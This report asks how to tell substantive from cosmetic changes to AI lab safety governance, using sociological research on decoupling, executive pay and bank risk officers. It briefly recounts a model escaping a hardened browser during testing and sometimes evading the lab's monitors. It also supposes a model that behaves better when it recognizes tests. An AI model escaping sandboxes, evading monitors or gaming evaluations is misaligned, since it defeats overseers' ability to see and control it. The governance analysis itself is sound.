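# Telling substantive from cosmetic reorganizations of AI lab safety governance

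## What an AI lab's safety governance consists of, and what counts as a real change

An AI company's safety governance consists of the people, bodies and rules, inside and outside the company, that can examine, delay or forbid its work on safety grounds. This report is mainly about the companies that train the most capable AI models, known in the field as labs: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). The lab that builds a new model still does much of the judging of whether it is safe enough to release, so it matters who at the lab can block a release.

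AI labs often reorganize their safety governance by forming board committees, setting up trusts, merging or dissolving safety teams, and rewriting safety policies. Some of these reorganizations change who can stop a dangerous product from shipping, while others change little besides the names. The press release may look the same in both cases.

### The parts

A board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive and has final authority over the company. Boards delegate some of their work to committees. OpenAI's nonprofit board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI (2025) said in an update on its voluntary commitments that the SSC oversees major model releases. The committee can also require safety measures, including halting a release.

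An outside trust influences a lab indirectly, by choosing directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect a majority of the company's board. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors.

Safety teams are the researchers and engineers who test models, build safeguards and monitor how people use a model after launch. They may hold no formal veto, but everyone above them depends on what they find. A lab may also place a staff advisory group between these teams and the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, reads the test results and recommends what to do. Anthropic gives a stronger role to a single employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides jointly with the chief executive.

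Finally, there are written safety frameworks, which specify which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the third version of DeepMind's framework. A framework doesn't stop anything by itself, but a person who wants to stop something can cite it.

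### One release, from test results to launch

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the decision rules for such a release, and the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, refers back to them. The rules cover three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

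Safety staff begin with automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can then ask for slower testing by experts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working through the new version, Astra found and used two other, previously unknown flaws. In expert-led sessions, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

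Under the framework, the SAG judges from such evidence whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cyberattacks, the first of its models at that level. Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the measures against each, the evidence that those measures work, and the remaining risk. OpenAI published a good deal of such evidence for Astra. For example, the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the protections.

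After receiving both reports, the SAG can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides. That person also appoints the SAG's members and may act without them; OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The SSC can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

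On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later it launched the model and published its *Safety overview* (2026), which acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Both announcements attribute the decisions to "we", without mentioning the SAG, the chief executive or the SSC. They show that OpenAI held the model back and then released it, but not whether anyone wanted a longer delay, or whether that person had the power to get one.

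The last steps differ at Anthropic. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve the periodic risk reports and the release plans that follow from them, and the board and the trust learn of their decisions afterwards. But the board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models pose much the same danger anyway.

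### Substantive and cosmetic change

When everyone from the test engineer to the board thinks a model is safe and worth selling, it goes out under almost any structure. The structure matters when safety and commercial interest pull apart, in situations like these:

- A test for dangerous capabilities gives an ambiguous result a week before an advertised launch.
- The safeguards fall short of the lab's own standard, and a rival has just released a comparable model.
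- An accident calls for a pause in training that would cost weeks of work.
- A safety team and a product team want the same computing power.
- An employee reports that the lab broke its own rules, and the news would upset a funding round.
- The next model will fail a written rule, and the lab can either hold the model back or rewrite the rule.
- The highest bidder for the company has a poor safety record.

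A reorganization is substantive if, in at least some situations, it changes who makes a decision or what they decide, compared with what would have happened under the old structure with everything else the same. Otherwise it is cosmetic.

This compares how two structures would handle the same situation, not how the lab behaved in two different years. A lab that delayed a launch in spring but none in autumn may simply have built a less dangerous model. A change in who decides counts even if the new person would decide the first few cases the same way, because a head of product and a head of safety work under different pressures and will probably disagree eventually. A substantive reorganization can also weaken safety, or strengthen it in one area and weaken it in another, as when a committee gains a say over releases but can no longer monitor training.

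Taken literally, the definition is too broad, because almost any reorganization changes some small decision. In practice, one also has to ask how often the affected situations arise and how much harm is at stake in them. Nobody can directly compare a lab's decisions under the old and new structures, since a lab has only one structure at a time. Outsiders have to rely on markers, which are visible facts that are more likely under a substantive change than under a cosmetic one, or the reverse. A promise of "stronger oversight" is a poor marker because a lab would make it in either case. A published rule that no model is released without a named committee's approval is a better marker, though the lab may still ignore it.

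### A renamed team and an unchanged name

Suppose a lab can't release a model unless the head of its Model Safety team signs off. The lab renames the team Trust and Resilience and moves it to a different division. The change is cosmetic, although newspapers report that the lab has scrapped its safety team, because the signature rule, the staff, the budget and the head all stay the same, as does the one person who can dismiss the head. Over the next year the lab prepares ten launches, and the head objects to two of them because the safeguards failed their tests. Both launches are delayed by a month, as they would have been before the reorganization.

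A second lab starts with the same team and the same rule, which gives the head of safety a veto over releases. It keeps the team's name, staff and web page, but changes one line of the release procedure so that the head of product decides "after consulting" the head of safety. Eight of the year's ten launches go ahead as they would have under the old rule, because nobody objects to them. The head of safety objects to the other two, but the head of product overrules the objections and the models ship on time. The lab has lost its safety veto, but outsiders see only ten on-time launches and an unchanged organization chart.

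These are two of four cases worth distinguishing. The table, also invented, shows what happens in each when a safeguard test fails shortly before launch.

| Case | What outsiders hear | Old structure | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain | A new board committee can hold releases | Chief executive launches | Committee holds the model back |
| Real loss | Nothing | Head of safety holds the model back | Head of product launches |
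| No change under a new name | The safety team has a new name and division | Head of safety holds the model back | Head of safety holds the model back |
| Real loss announced as a gain | A senior safety council replaces a mid-level sign-off | Head of safety holds the model back | Council objects, chief executive launches |

A reorganization that weakens safety governance is easiest to misread when the lab announces it as an improvement. For example, a lab may replace its head of safety with a council whose members are more senior, meet more often and are named in the announcement, but have less power. The verbs in the council's rules give a first clue, since a body that "approves" decisions has a power to block them that a body that "advises" or "reviews" lacks. They are only a clue because an organization's practice can differ from its written rules for years, which organizational scholars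 call decoupling.

### Mission statements and legal form

OpenAI's tax filings for 2022 and 2023 gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI removed the word "safely" in its filing for 2024. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, objects that it will be hard to hold the company's boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. That is a claim about future decisions, so the definition applies. The deletion is substantive if a court, a regulator or a director would have used the old word to block something and cannot do so with the new text, and cosmetic otherwise.

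Legal form is a harder case. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose charters name one or more public benefits. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance those benefits against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may weigh other people's interests only so far as this serves the stockholders financially, according to *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley.

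The duty to balance is weak. Only stockholders can sue to enforce it, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The public, whom the benefit in the charter is meant to serve, cannot sue. A director satisfies the duty by making a decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. The company must give its stockholders a report on the benefit every two years but need not publish it. Anthropic does publish its report and plans to do so annually, and Anthropic (2026) included a closing commentary from the trust. Leaving PBC status also became easier in 2020, when, as Cooley notes, Delaware dropped the supermajority vote required to convert in either direction.

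So the form lets directors put safety ahead of profit, and it protects them about as well if they do the opposite. It differs most clearly from a conventional corporation when the company is sold. Directors who sell control of a conventional corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for the stockholders. In July 2026 a Delaware court ruled for the first time on the duties of PBC directors and found that they must balance all three interests in a sale too, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A PBC board could presumably reject the highest bidder because of that bidder's safety record, which a conventional board would struggle to justify. Becoming a PBC is therefore a substantive change, at least in a sale, if the directors want to use this freedom, which depends a good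 deal on who chose them.

### Six questions to ask of a reorganization

A reorganization can move power in several places, and six questions cover most of them.

1. Who appoints and dismisses the people responsible for safety? Members of OpenAI's SAG serve one-year terms at the chief executive's choice, which is an awkward position from which to oppose the chief executive.
2. Who can undo the arrangement? If investors or managers can abolish a trust by a vote, the trustees hold their powers on loan.
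3. Who can stop a release? Advice and a veto look alike until someone ignores the advice.
4. Who has the staff and information to investigate? A committee that sees only what management sends it can block a launch in theory and will rarely know when to.
5. Who can change or waive the rules? At OpenAI the chief executive decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework after hearing the SAG, subject to reversal by the board. At Anthropic the board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the trust.
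6. Has anyone used the power at a cost? A lab that gives up money, time or competitive position for safety, as OpenAI reported doing in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), offers evidence that no organization chart can supply.

A reorganization can change one governance power without changing another. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its trust the right to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). This expanded the trust's formal power to investigate but did not change the power to stop a release.

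## Why organizations adopt structures they do not use

A trust's right to request an outside review makes no difference until the trust uses it. Many organizations adopt rules, offices and committees that they then leave idle, or that operate with little effect on the organization's work. Sociologists call this decoupling and have studied it since the 1970s in schools, government agencies and large corporations. Their research helps explain why a company would create a structure it doesn't use, and why outsiders often fail to notice.

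### Structure as a source of legitimacy

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt formal structures partly because society comes to expect certain departments and procedures of any responsible organization, and one without them looks negligent. They called these shared beliefs "myths" because people take the value of the structures for granted without checking what they achieve. Most theorists of the time assumed that organizations have departments, rules and reporting lines because these help to coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan challenged this assumption with research showing that people often broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and made inspections too vague to control much.

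Safety was one of their examples. Once the public cared about safety at work, organizations needed safety rules, departments and programs. A No Smoking sign helped protect a company from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforced it. Economic forecasts worked similarly. Even if nobody read or believed them, they reassured investors, and after a failure managers could cite them to show that they had been prudent.

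An organization that adopts a structure for appearances still has to get its work done, and general rules often fit particular cases badly. It could refuse the structure and lose support, or cut itself off from outsiders. It could admit that the structure doesn't suit the work, which would defeat the point of having it. It could promise reform, but that would concede that the present structure is inadequate. Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations more often keep the structure and loosen its connection to the work. Managers delegate to professionals and don't watch them closely. They also keep goals vague and data on results out of view. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's account, make it their goal to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

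An organization that adopts structures it does not use depends on what Meyer and Rowan called a logic of confidence, in which everyone assumes that everyone else is competent and acting in good faith. An inspection would violate that assumption and might turn up something embarrassing, so managers keep inspections few and ceremonial. Accreditors, trustees and government agencies also avoid looking too closely. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, since people inside often believe in the structure and work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. By the same reasoning, a lab's safety staff could be sincere, and its executives sincerely proud of them, even if the staff's findings never changed a launch.

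Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to vary among organizations. They thought that where customers can easily judge a product, survival depends on efficiency and managers inspect work closely. Where results are hard to judge, as in schools, survival depends more on outsiders' confidence. An AI lab seems to belong in both groups. Customers soon find out whether a model writes good code, but they can't easily tell whether a safeguard would hold against a determined attacker, or whether a committee would have stopped a more dangerous model. If the theory applies to parts of an organization as well as to the whole, a lab would manage its safety governance more loosely than its products.

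The theory also predicts that organizations in the same industry will have similar formal structures but different practices. The fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks is therefore weak evidence that any of them follows its own.

### Unused rules and ineffective rules

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reviewed the later research and distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, a rule or body exists on paper but the organization doesn't use it. In means–ends decoupling, the organization uses the rule or body as written, but it doesn't achieve its purpose. They argued that the second kind had become more common and more consequential, while researchers still looked mainly for the first. Outsiders increasingly demand transparency and accountability, which pushes organizations to do what their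 policies say.

Suppose a lab's framework requires experts to test every powerful model before release. If managers habitually skip the tests when the schedule is tight, that is policy–practice decoupling. If the experts run every test on time but the model recognizes the tests and behaves better during them, that would be means–ends decoupling, because the lab has followed its rules without learning how the model will behave with customers. Monitors like those that GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded in testing carry a similar risk, since a lab could operate them exactly as its rules require and still miss what they are meant to catch.

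An auditor who checks whether a lab follows its rules can find rules that the lab ignores but miss rules that it follows and that do little for safety. Pressure to comply may even make the second problem worse, because a lab that has to prove its compliance will prefer rules that make proof easy, such as a fixed list of tests, to a search for dangers that nobody has listed.

A substantive change may not be effective. For example, a committee that blocks launches based on a flawed test has changed who decides, but it may not make anyone safer. If the committee never uses its veto when safety and commercial interests conflict, it has changed nothing.

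Bromley and Powell expected three consequences when organizations try to monitor work whose results are hard to see: more complicated internal structures, continual reform, and a drift of resources away from the main goal. Frequent reorganization of a lab's safety work therefore needn't be a sign of bad faith, because it could come from people who follow their rules faithfully but can't tell whether the rules work.

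A gap between policy and practice needn't be deliberate. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations, and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged unintentionally. An outsider assessing whether a new committee has any power can usually ignore motive.

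### Incentive plans without incentives

Decoupling is hard to measure because researchers need records of both what an organization promised and what it did. James Westphal and Edward Zajac, two management scholars, found such records in executive pay. During the 1980s, shareholders of large American companies worried that chief executives were serving themselves. One popular remedy was the long-term incentive plan, which pays executives only if the company meets performance goals over several years. Companies described new plans in their proxy statements, the documents they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. They also disclosed there whether they had granted the chief executive anything under the plan.

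Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades. A substantial number adopted a long-term incentive plan for their chief executive and then made little or no use of it, especially where the chief executive was powerful or the company had performed poorly. Later adopters were less likely to use their plans and more often seemed to want the appearance of having one. If safety committees spread in the same way, those announced by later adopters would deserve more suspicion.

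Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, then asked whether investors could tell the difference. The 408 companies in their sample adopted 197 plans between 1985 and 1991 and granted nothing under 102 of them. Westphal and Zajac measured the "excess return" on each company's shares, which is the return above that expected from the movements of comparable stocks. The table gives the average excess returns for the two days ending on the day the company mailed its proxy statement.

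| Companies | Plan used | Plan not used |
|---|---|---|
| All that adopted a plan | 1.85% | 2.13% |
| Those that said the plan served shareholders' interests | 2.15% | 2.83% |
| Those that gave no such explanation | 1.44% | 1.37% |

Investors rewarded unused plans about as well as used ones. The explanation a company gave for its plan affected their reaction more than whether the company used it, although the two researchers had found earlier that the explanation did not reflect any difference in the plans themselves. The gains also lasted, with excess returns over about a year averaging 1.59% for used plans and 1.96% for unused ones. Large institutional investors seem to have been no better than others at telling the two apart, since unused plans also earned a positive reaction at companies where institutions held a lot of the stock.

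Proxy statements contained a clue to whether a company would use its plan. Companies in the sample that made no grants when they adopted a plan made none through the end of the study, though shareholders at the time had no reason to know this. The equivalent for a new safety committee might be a first meeting date, a staff and a pending decision to review. A committee announced without any of these may still acquire them, but the announcement alone is poor evidence that it will.

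Unused plans also seem to have protected chief executives from other reforms. Institutional investors wanted companies to stop letting the chief executive chair the board and to appoint more outside directors. Companies that had adopted an unused plan in the previous three years were less likely to do either. Westphal and Zajac's estimates imply that these companies' odds of separating the two jobs in a given year were less than half those of companies that had adopted no plan. If a company had also said that its plan served shareholders, its odds were about one-seventh those of companies that had adopted no plan.

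Part of this may have another cause, since a chief executive strong enough to leave a pay plan unused is probably strong enough to remain board chair. Westphal and Zajac controlled for several measures of the board's prior strength, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. If their interpretation is right, a cosmetic reform can do harm by reducing pressure for a real one. For example, a lab that announced a powerless safety council might face fewer demands for independent directors.

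### Buybacks, powerful chief executives and shared directors

The two researchers ran a second test on share buybacks. In a buyback program, the board authorizes the company to buy a certain number of its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders. The program doesn't set a date for the purchases, and managers may buy few of the shares or none.

In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied 412 large companies during a boom in stock buyback programs. The companies adopted 544 programs between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. On average, companies bought 9% of the available shares per program in a year.

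They rated chief executives as more powerful if they had served longer than their directors, had been in office when more of the directors joined, chaired the board themselves, and faced directors who owned little stock. Companies with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their programs. Companies also carried out less if they shared a director with a firm that had neglected its own buybacks or incentive plans, which suggests directors carried the idea from one board to another. A company that had left an incentive plan unused was also more likely to neglect a later buyback. Most of these associations were stronger at companies with powerful chief executives.

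The estimated effects were modest. A chief executive whose power was one standard deviation above average was associated with a drop of about 0.4 percentage points in the proportion bought each year. Ties to companies that had bought none of their shares, rather than all of them, were associated with a drop of about 2 points. Knowing that a lab's chief executive picked the board therefore gives an outsider a fairly weak reason to doubt a new oversight body. The lab's record of keeping earlier promises, including those on other subjects, is also worth checking.

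Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) describes a later study in which Zajac and Westphal examined investors' reactions to 860 buyback plans from 1980 to 1994. The reactions turned from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, as investors came to believe that executives would waste spare cash unless someone took it away. They then kept improving even though companies carried out less and less of what they announced.

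This doesn't prove that every investor was fooled. As Westphal and Zajac noted, a skeptical investor's response to a buyback depends partly on whether other investors are skeptical, because they also affect the share price. A regulator or prospective employee who reads about a lab's new safety committee gains nothing from other people believing in it, and so has more reason to check. But checking is harder, because a lab's disagreements over a launch usually stay inside the lab, while anyone can count the shares a company has bought.

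### When courts accept the structure as proof

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that law often produces empty structures. Her *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) examined how American employers responded to civil rights law, which forbade discrimination but did not specify how to comply. Employers responded with visible measures such as antidiscrimination offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Some of these changed how managers hired and promoted people, while others left managers' discretion intact. Westphal and Zajac cite a case that Edelman and colleagues observed at a small liberal arts college, where an affirmative action officer issued policy statements that met the legal requirements and kept discretion over actual hiring and promotion.

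In Edelman's account, personnel professionals spread the idea that a good employer has such offices and procedures, and judges came to share it. Employers had in effect helped to set the standard by which the courts judged them. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analyzed about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more willing to treat the mere presence of a grievance procedure or a policy as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether it worked.

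Labs have similar openings under AI law because they know far more than most judges about what a safety framework should contain. A court deciding whether a lab took reasonable care may find it easier to confirm that the lab had a framework and a safety committee than to judge a test of dangerous capabilities. The balancing duty of public benefit corporations raises the same difficulty, since a well-documented procedure helps directors show they met it. But civil rights law is only an analogy, and a regulator with technical staff could ask better questions than the judges in Edelman's cases did.

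### Empty structures can gain force

Decoupling doesn't always last. The sociologist Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school for *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). The school had long professed accountability while its teachers ran their classrooms much as they liked. Then a new principal, with a mandate to enforce accountability standards, began monitoring what teachers did. Hallett called this recoupling, when practice comes to match a structure that had been largely ceremonial. Teachers lost their settled ways of working, no longer knew what the principal expected, and fought back.

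*From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik's study of a government agency in a post-Communist country, shows how a structure adopted for show can gradually come into use. The agency had officially adopted a formula-based budgeting method, but its leaders kept allocating money at their own discretion. To appear to follow the method, they needed people who could produce the right documents, and people with those skills tended to believe in it. As these newcomers grew in number and influence and longer-serving staff left, the agency began to use the method to allocate money.

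These are single cases, so we can't tell from them how often organizations start using a structure that was empty at first. They do show that a year of inactivity is not enough reason to dismiss a new safety committee. The committee may give a later chief executive or a determined safety researcher a title, a written mandate and a right to information that they would otherwise have to fight for. Tilcsik's mechanism could presumably also work in reverse. If the people who believe in a safety rule leave and their successors see it as paperwork, the rule may lose its force even though its wording stays the same.

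When people start enforcing a dormant rule, those it constrains usually complain, as happened at Hallett's school. Disputes between a lab's safety and product staff can therefore be a sign that someone has begun to enforce a rule, even though they look bad in the press.

### Ethics teams inside technology companies

Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila applied these ideas to the technology industry in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They interviewed workers responsible for bringing ethical principles into AI product development. The workers described companies whose policies, practices and outcomes did not match. These companies prioritized launch dates, so workers struggled to get attention for ethical concerns. The companies also rewarded what they could measure, and ethics was hard to quantify.

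The third obstacle was reorganization. Ethics workers relied on knowing which engineer had built what, and on product managers who trusted them enough to listen. Each time a company reshuffled its teams, they had to find new contacts and start again. A reshuffle that looks cosmetic because it leaves every written power in place can therefore still weaken a team whose influence rests on personal relationships. If launches that the team would once have delayed now go ahead, the change is substantive.

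The ethics workers had no formal power to stop a product, so they relied on persuasion, and those who objected took a personal risk. The researchers found that this risk fell most heavily on people from marginalized groups. The evidence comes from the workers themselves, and product managers might have given a different account. Ethics work also covers problems such as unfair treatment of users, which differ from the catastrophic dangers that safety frameworks address. But a safety team with no veto, under pressure to meet a launch date, is in much the same position.

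### What each kind of decoupling looks like from outside

None of the studies above supplies a ready-made test for AI labs. The table sets out what their findings would lead one to expect.

| Where to look | Rule or body in working use | Policy–practice decoupling | Means–ends decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | Some change or slip after an objection | They go ahead whatever the rule requires | They follow the rule, sometimes at a cost |
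| Records | Dated decisions, with reasons | A charter and a list of members, with few dated acts | Many complete reports, mostly about procedure |
| Staff | Enough people to investigate | Vacant posts, or members with no staff | Many people, busy with documentation |
| Outside inspection | Inspectors see both decisions and results | The lab avoids it or restricts it to documents | The lab passes audits of its compliance |
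| After an accident | Investigators find an error and the lab corrects it | Investigators find that someone skipped a step | Investigators find that everyone followed the steps |
| Later reforms | Changes respond to particular failures | New bodies appear while old ones stand idle | Staff revise the rules again and again |

Means–ends decoupling is the harder of the two to recognize because the lab can show evidence of real effort, such as a delayed launch or heavy spending on tests. To find the problem, an outsider has to ask what the tests measure and whether they would have caught past failures, which takes technical knowledge more than knowledge of the organization chart.

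Policy–practice decoupling, in which an organization adopts a rule but doesn't follow it, is easier to expose, but only when the rule should have applied. A committee that has never blocked a launch may be powerless, or it may be so credible that product teams fix problems before they bring it a model. Its influence would then show up in earlier drafts and postponed submissions, which outsiders rarely see. A launch that goes ahead on schedule after the safeguards have failed the lab's own published standard is much stronger evidence that the committee has no working veto.

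## Which features of oversight bodies changed behaviour in other industries

Some oversight bodies change how companies behave. Banks, large employers and factories have to report a lot about themselves to regulators and shareholders, so researchers can compare the structures a company set up with how it later behaved. These industries are not much like AI development, but they have had risk officers, compliance committees and promises of self-policing for decades, and they include far more companies to compare than there are leading AI labs.

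### The risk officer's rank and pay

A trader whose bonus depends on this year's profit has a reason to take bets that usually make a little money but occasionally lose a lot. Many banks employ a chief risk officer to limit such bets across the whole company. Many people blamed the financial crisis of 2007–2008 on failures in banks' risk management, according to *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (Ellul, 2015), a review of the research.

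Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks with stronger risk officers had suffered less. They also considered the possibility that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors and give them no real power, which would be policy–practice decoupling. Their sample was 72 of the largest listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets. From annual reports and proxy statements they built an index of six facts about each bank for each year from 1994 to 2009:

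- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average across banks

Their main measure of danger was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk during it, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, a score one standard deviation higher predicted 5% to 13% less tail risk in the following year, depending on the statistical model. For the average bank, that would reduce tail risk from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

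The 13% estimate is the most relevant to reorganizations because it comes from comparing each bank with itself over time. But after a scare, a bank may promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets in the same year, without the promotion causing the sale. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. That trend probably influenced a bank's own structure, and they saw no reason why it would affect the bank's losses years later in any other way. The result held, though it depends on that assumption, and they think both explanations are partly true.

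No single item in the index seems to explain its link to tail risk. When the two researchers replaced the index with separate measures of the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's committee, neither predicted tail risk in the comparison of each bank with itself over time. They also initially found that higher-scoring banks held fewer of the risky mortgage securities behind the crisis, but that difference faded when they controlled more carefully for bank size.

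In 1994, 40% of these banks had a chief risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, including those that were about to lose the most, so the title alone no longer distinguished one bank from another. The risk officer's pay still distinguished them, since even in 2009 he or she was among the five best-paid executives at fewer than half the banks. Having a "head of safety" may already tell us as little about an AI lab.

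### Who the risk officer answers to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared how 372 American banks were organized in 2006 with how their shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008. The average bank's shares fell 38%. Banks with a chief risk officer on the executive board did no better than the rest, and neither did banks whose boards had a dedicated risk committee.

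For 85 of the larger banks, the researchers also found out whom the risk officer reported to. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board of directors had returns about 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. Aebi and colleagues suggest this is because a chief executive wants growth and a risk officer wants to restrain it, so a warning that has to pass through the chief executive may not reach the board.

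These numbers imply a gap of about 52 points between the two kinds of bank, twice what the average bank in this group lost, which is too big to take at face value. Only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so a few unusual banks could have produced the whole difference. The researchers also had no good way to correct for banks choosing their own reporting lines. The direction of the result is plausible, and it was the same when they measured profits instead of share prices. The result is a mild reason to worry about a body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations go to the chief executive who appoints its members.

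In the same data, once Aebi and colleagues accounted for how often risk committees met, banks whose committee seldom met had worse returns than banks without one. Each extra meeting a year went with a return about five points higher. On their main estimates, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year before the bank did as well as one without a committee, and the average committee met about four times. Only about twenty of the banks had a risk committee, so this threshold is very rough. But a lab could easily publish how often its committee meets, and that is more informative than whether the committee exists.

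### Independent and expert directors

Neither more independent directors nor more directors who understood the business did much for banks in the crisis, although reformers often ask for both. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with a larger share of independent directors, or with more directors from finance, did no better than others and in some comparisons did worse. Other researchers they cite found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards lost more, and that banks with more financial expertise on the board took more risk before the crisis. However, one study of about 300 American banks found that those with more independent boards did better.

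A likely reason for the poor results is that the directors were independent of management but wanted what the shareholders wanted, which before 2007 was higher returns. Directors who understood finance knew how to get them. If this explanation is right, the number of outsiders on an AI lab's board matters less than what they are there to protect. A director who represents investors and one elected by a safety-minded trust may both count as independent.

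A risk officer gains little from reporting directly to the board if the board is keener on the risky project than the chief executive is.

### Making it someone's job

The best evidence on named responsibility comes from efforts to get more women and Black people into management. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) surveyed 708 private American workplaces about the diversity programs they had used since 1971. They matched the answers to each workplace's annual federal reports on the race and sex of its managers. Then they compared each workplace before and after it adopted a program, allowing for nationwide trends.

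The table shows how the odds of a manager belonging to each group changed while a program was in place. The odds are the number of managers in the group divided by the number outside it. A dash means no statistically clear change.

| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
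| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking groups | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |

The first three programs make a particular person or group responsible for results. Affirmative action plans are included because federal rules require contractors to put a named official in charge of them. The other four programs try to change managers' attitudes or help individual employees, and their effects are inconsistent. Some of them worked better in workplaces that had also made someone responsible. For example, white women benefited more from training in those workplaces, and Black women benefited more from mentoring.

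Kalev and colleagues' explanation is that managers busy with production quotas and financial targets neglect a goal that is everyone's responsibility but nobody's main job. Many employers still chose the weaker programs. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces offered diversity training, while 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff.

The percentage increases reflect small absolute changes. On average, a diversity committee raised the proportion of managers who were Black women from 1.4% to 1.8%. The federal reports also put everyone above first-line supervisor into one category, so they can't show whether anyone reached a senior post. And an employer may set up a committee when it has already decided to promote different people. The researchers checked for this in several ways, including looking only at workplaces that eventually adopted the program in question, and the results barely changed.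 These checks weaken the objection but can't rule out, for example, a new chief executive who set up the committee and changed promotions at the same time.

*How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, a follow-up by Kalev and Dobbin, tracked more than 800 firms over more than three decades. It again found that task forces worked well and that policies which existed mainly on paper often made matters worse. Mentoring had better results than in the earlier study. These findings are encouraging, but they come from two of the three original researchers, so they are not an independent replication.

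Companies that adopted executive incentive plans late were less likely to actually use them. But in 2006, Kalev and colleagues found that diversity programs did not work better at the employers that adopted them first. So an outsider probably shouldn't make too much of whether a lab set up a safety committee early or late.

For a lab, the closest equivalent of a diversity manager is a person whose main job is to find reasons a model might be unsafe and who is accountable for missing one. Training all engineers in responsible AI, or adding safety to their performance reviews, resembles the weaker programs. A lab that replaces a safety team with a promise that safety is everyone's job gives up the feature with the best record in this research.

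### Inspections, lawsuits and promises under threat

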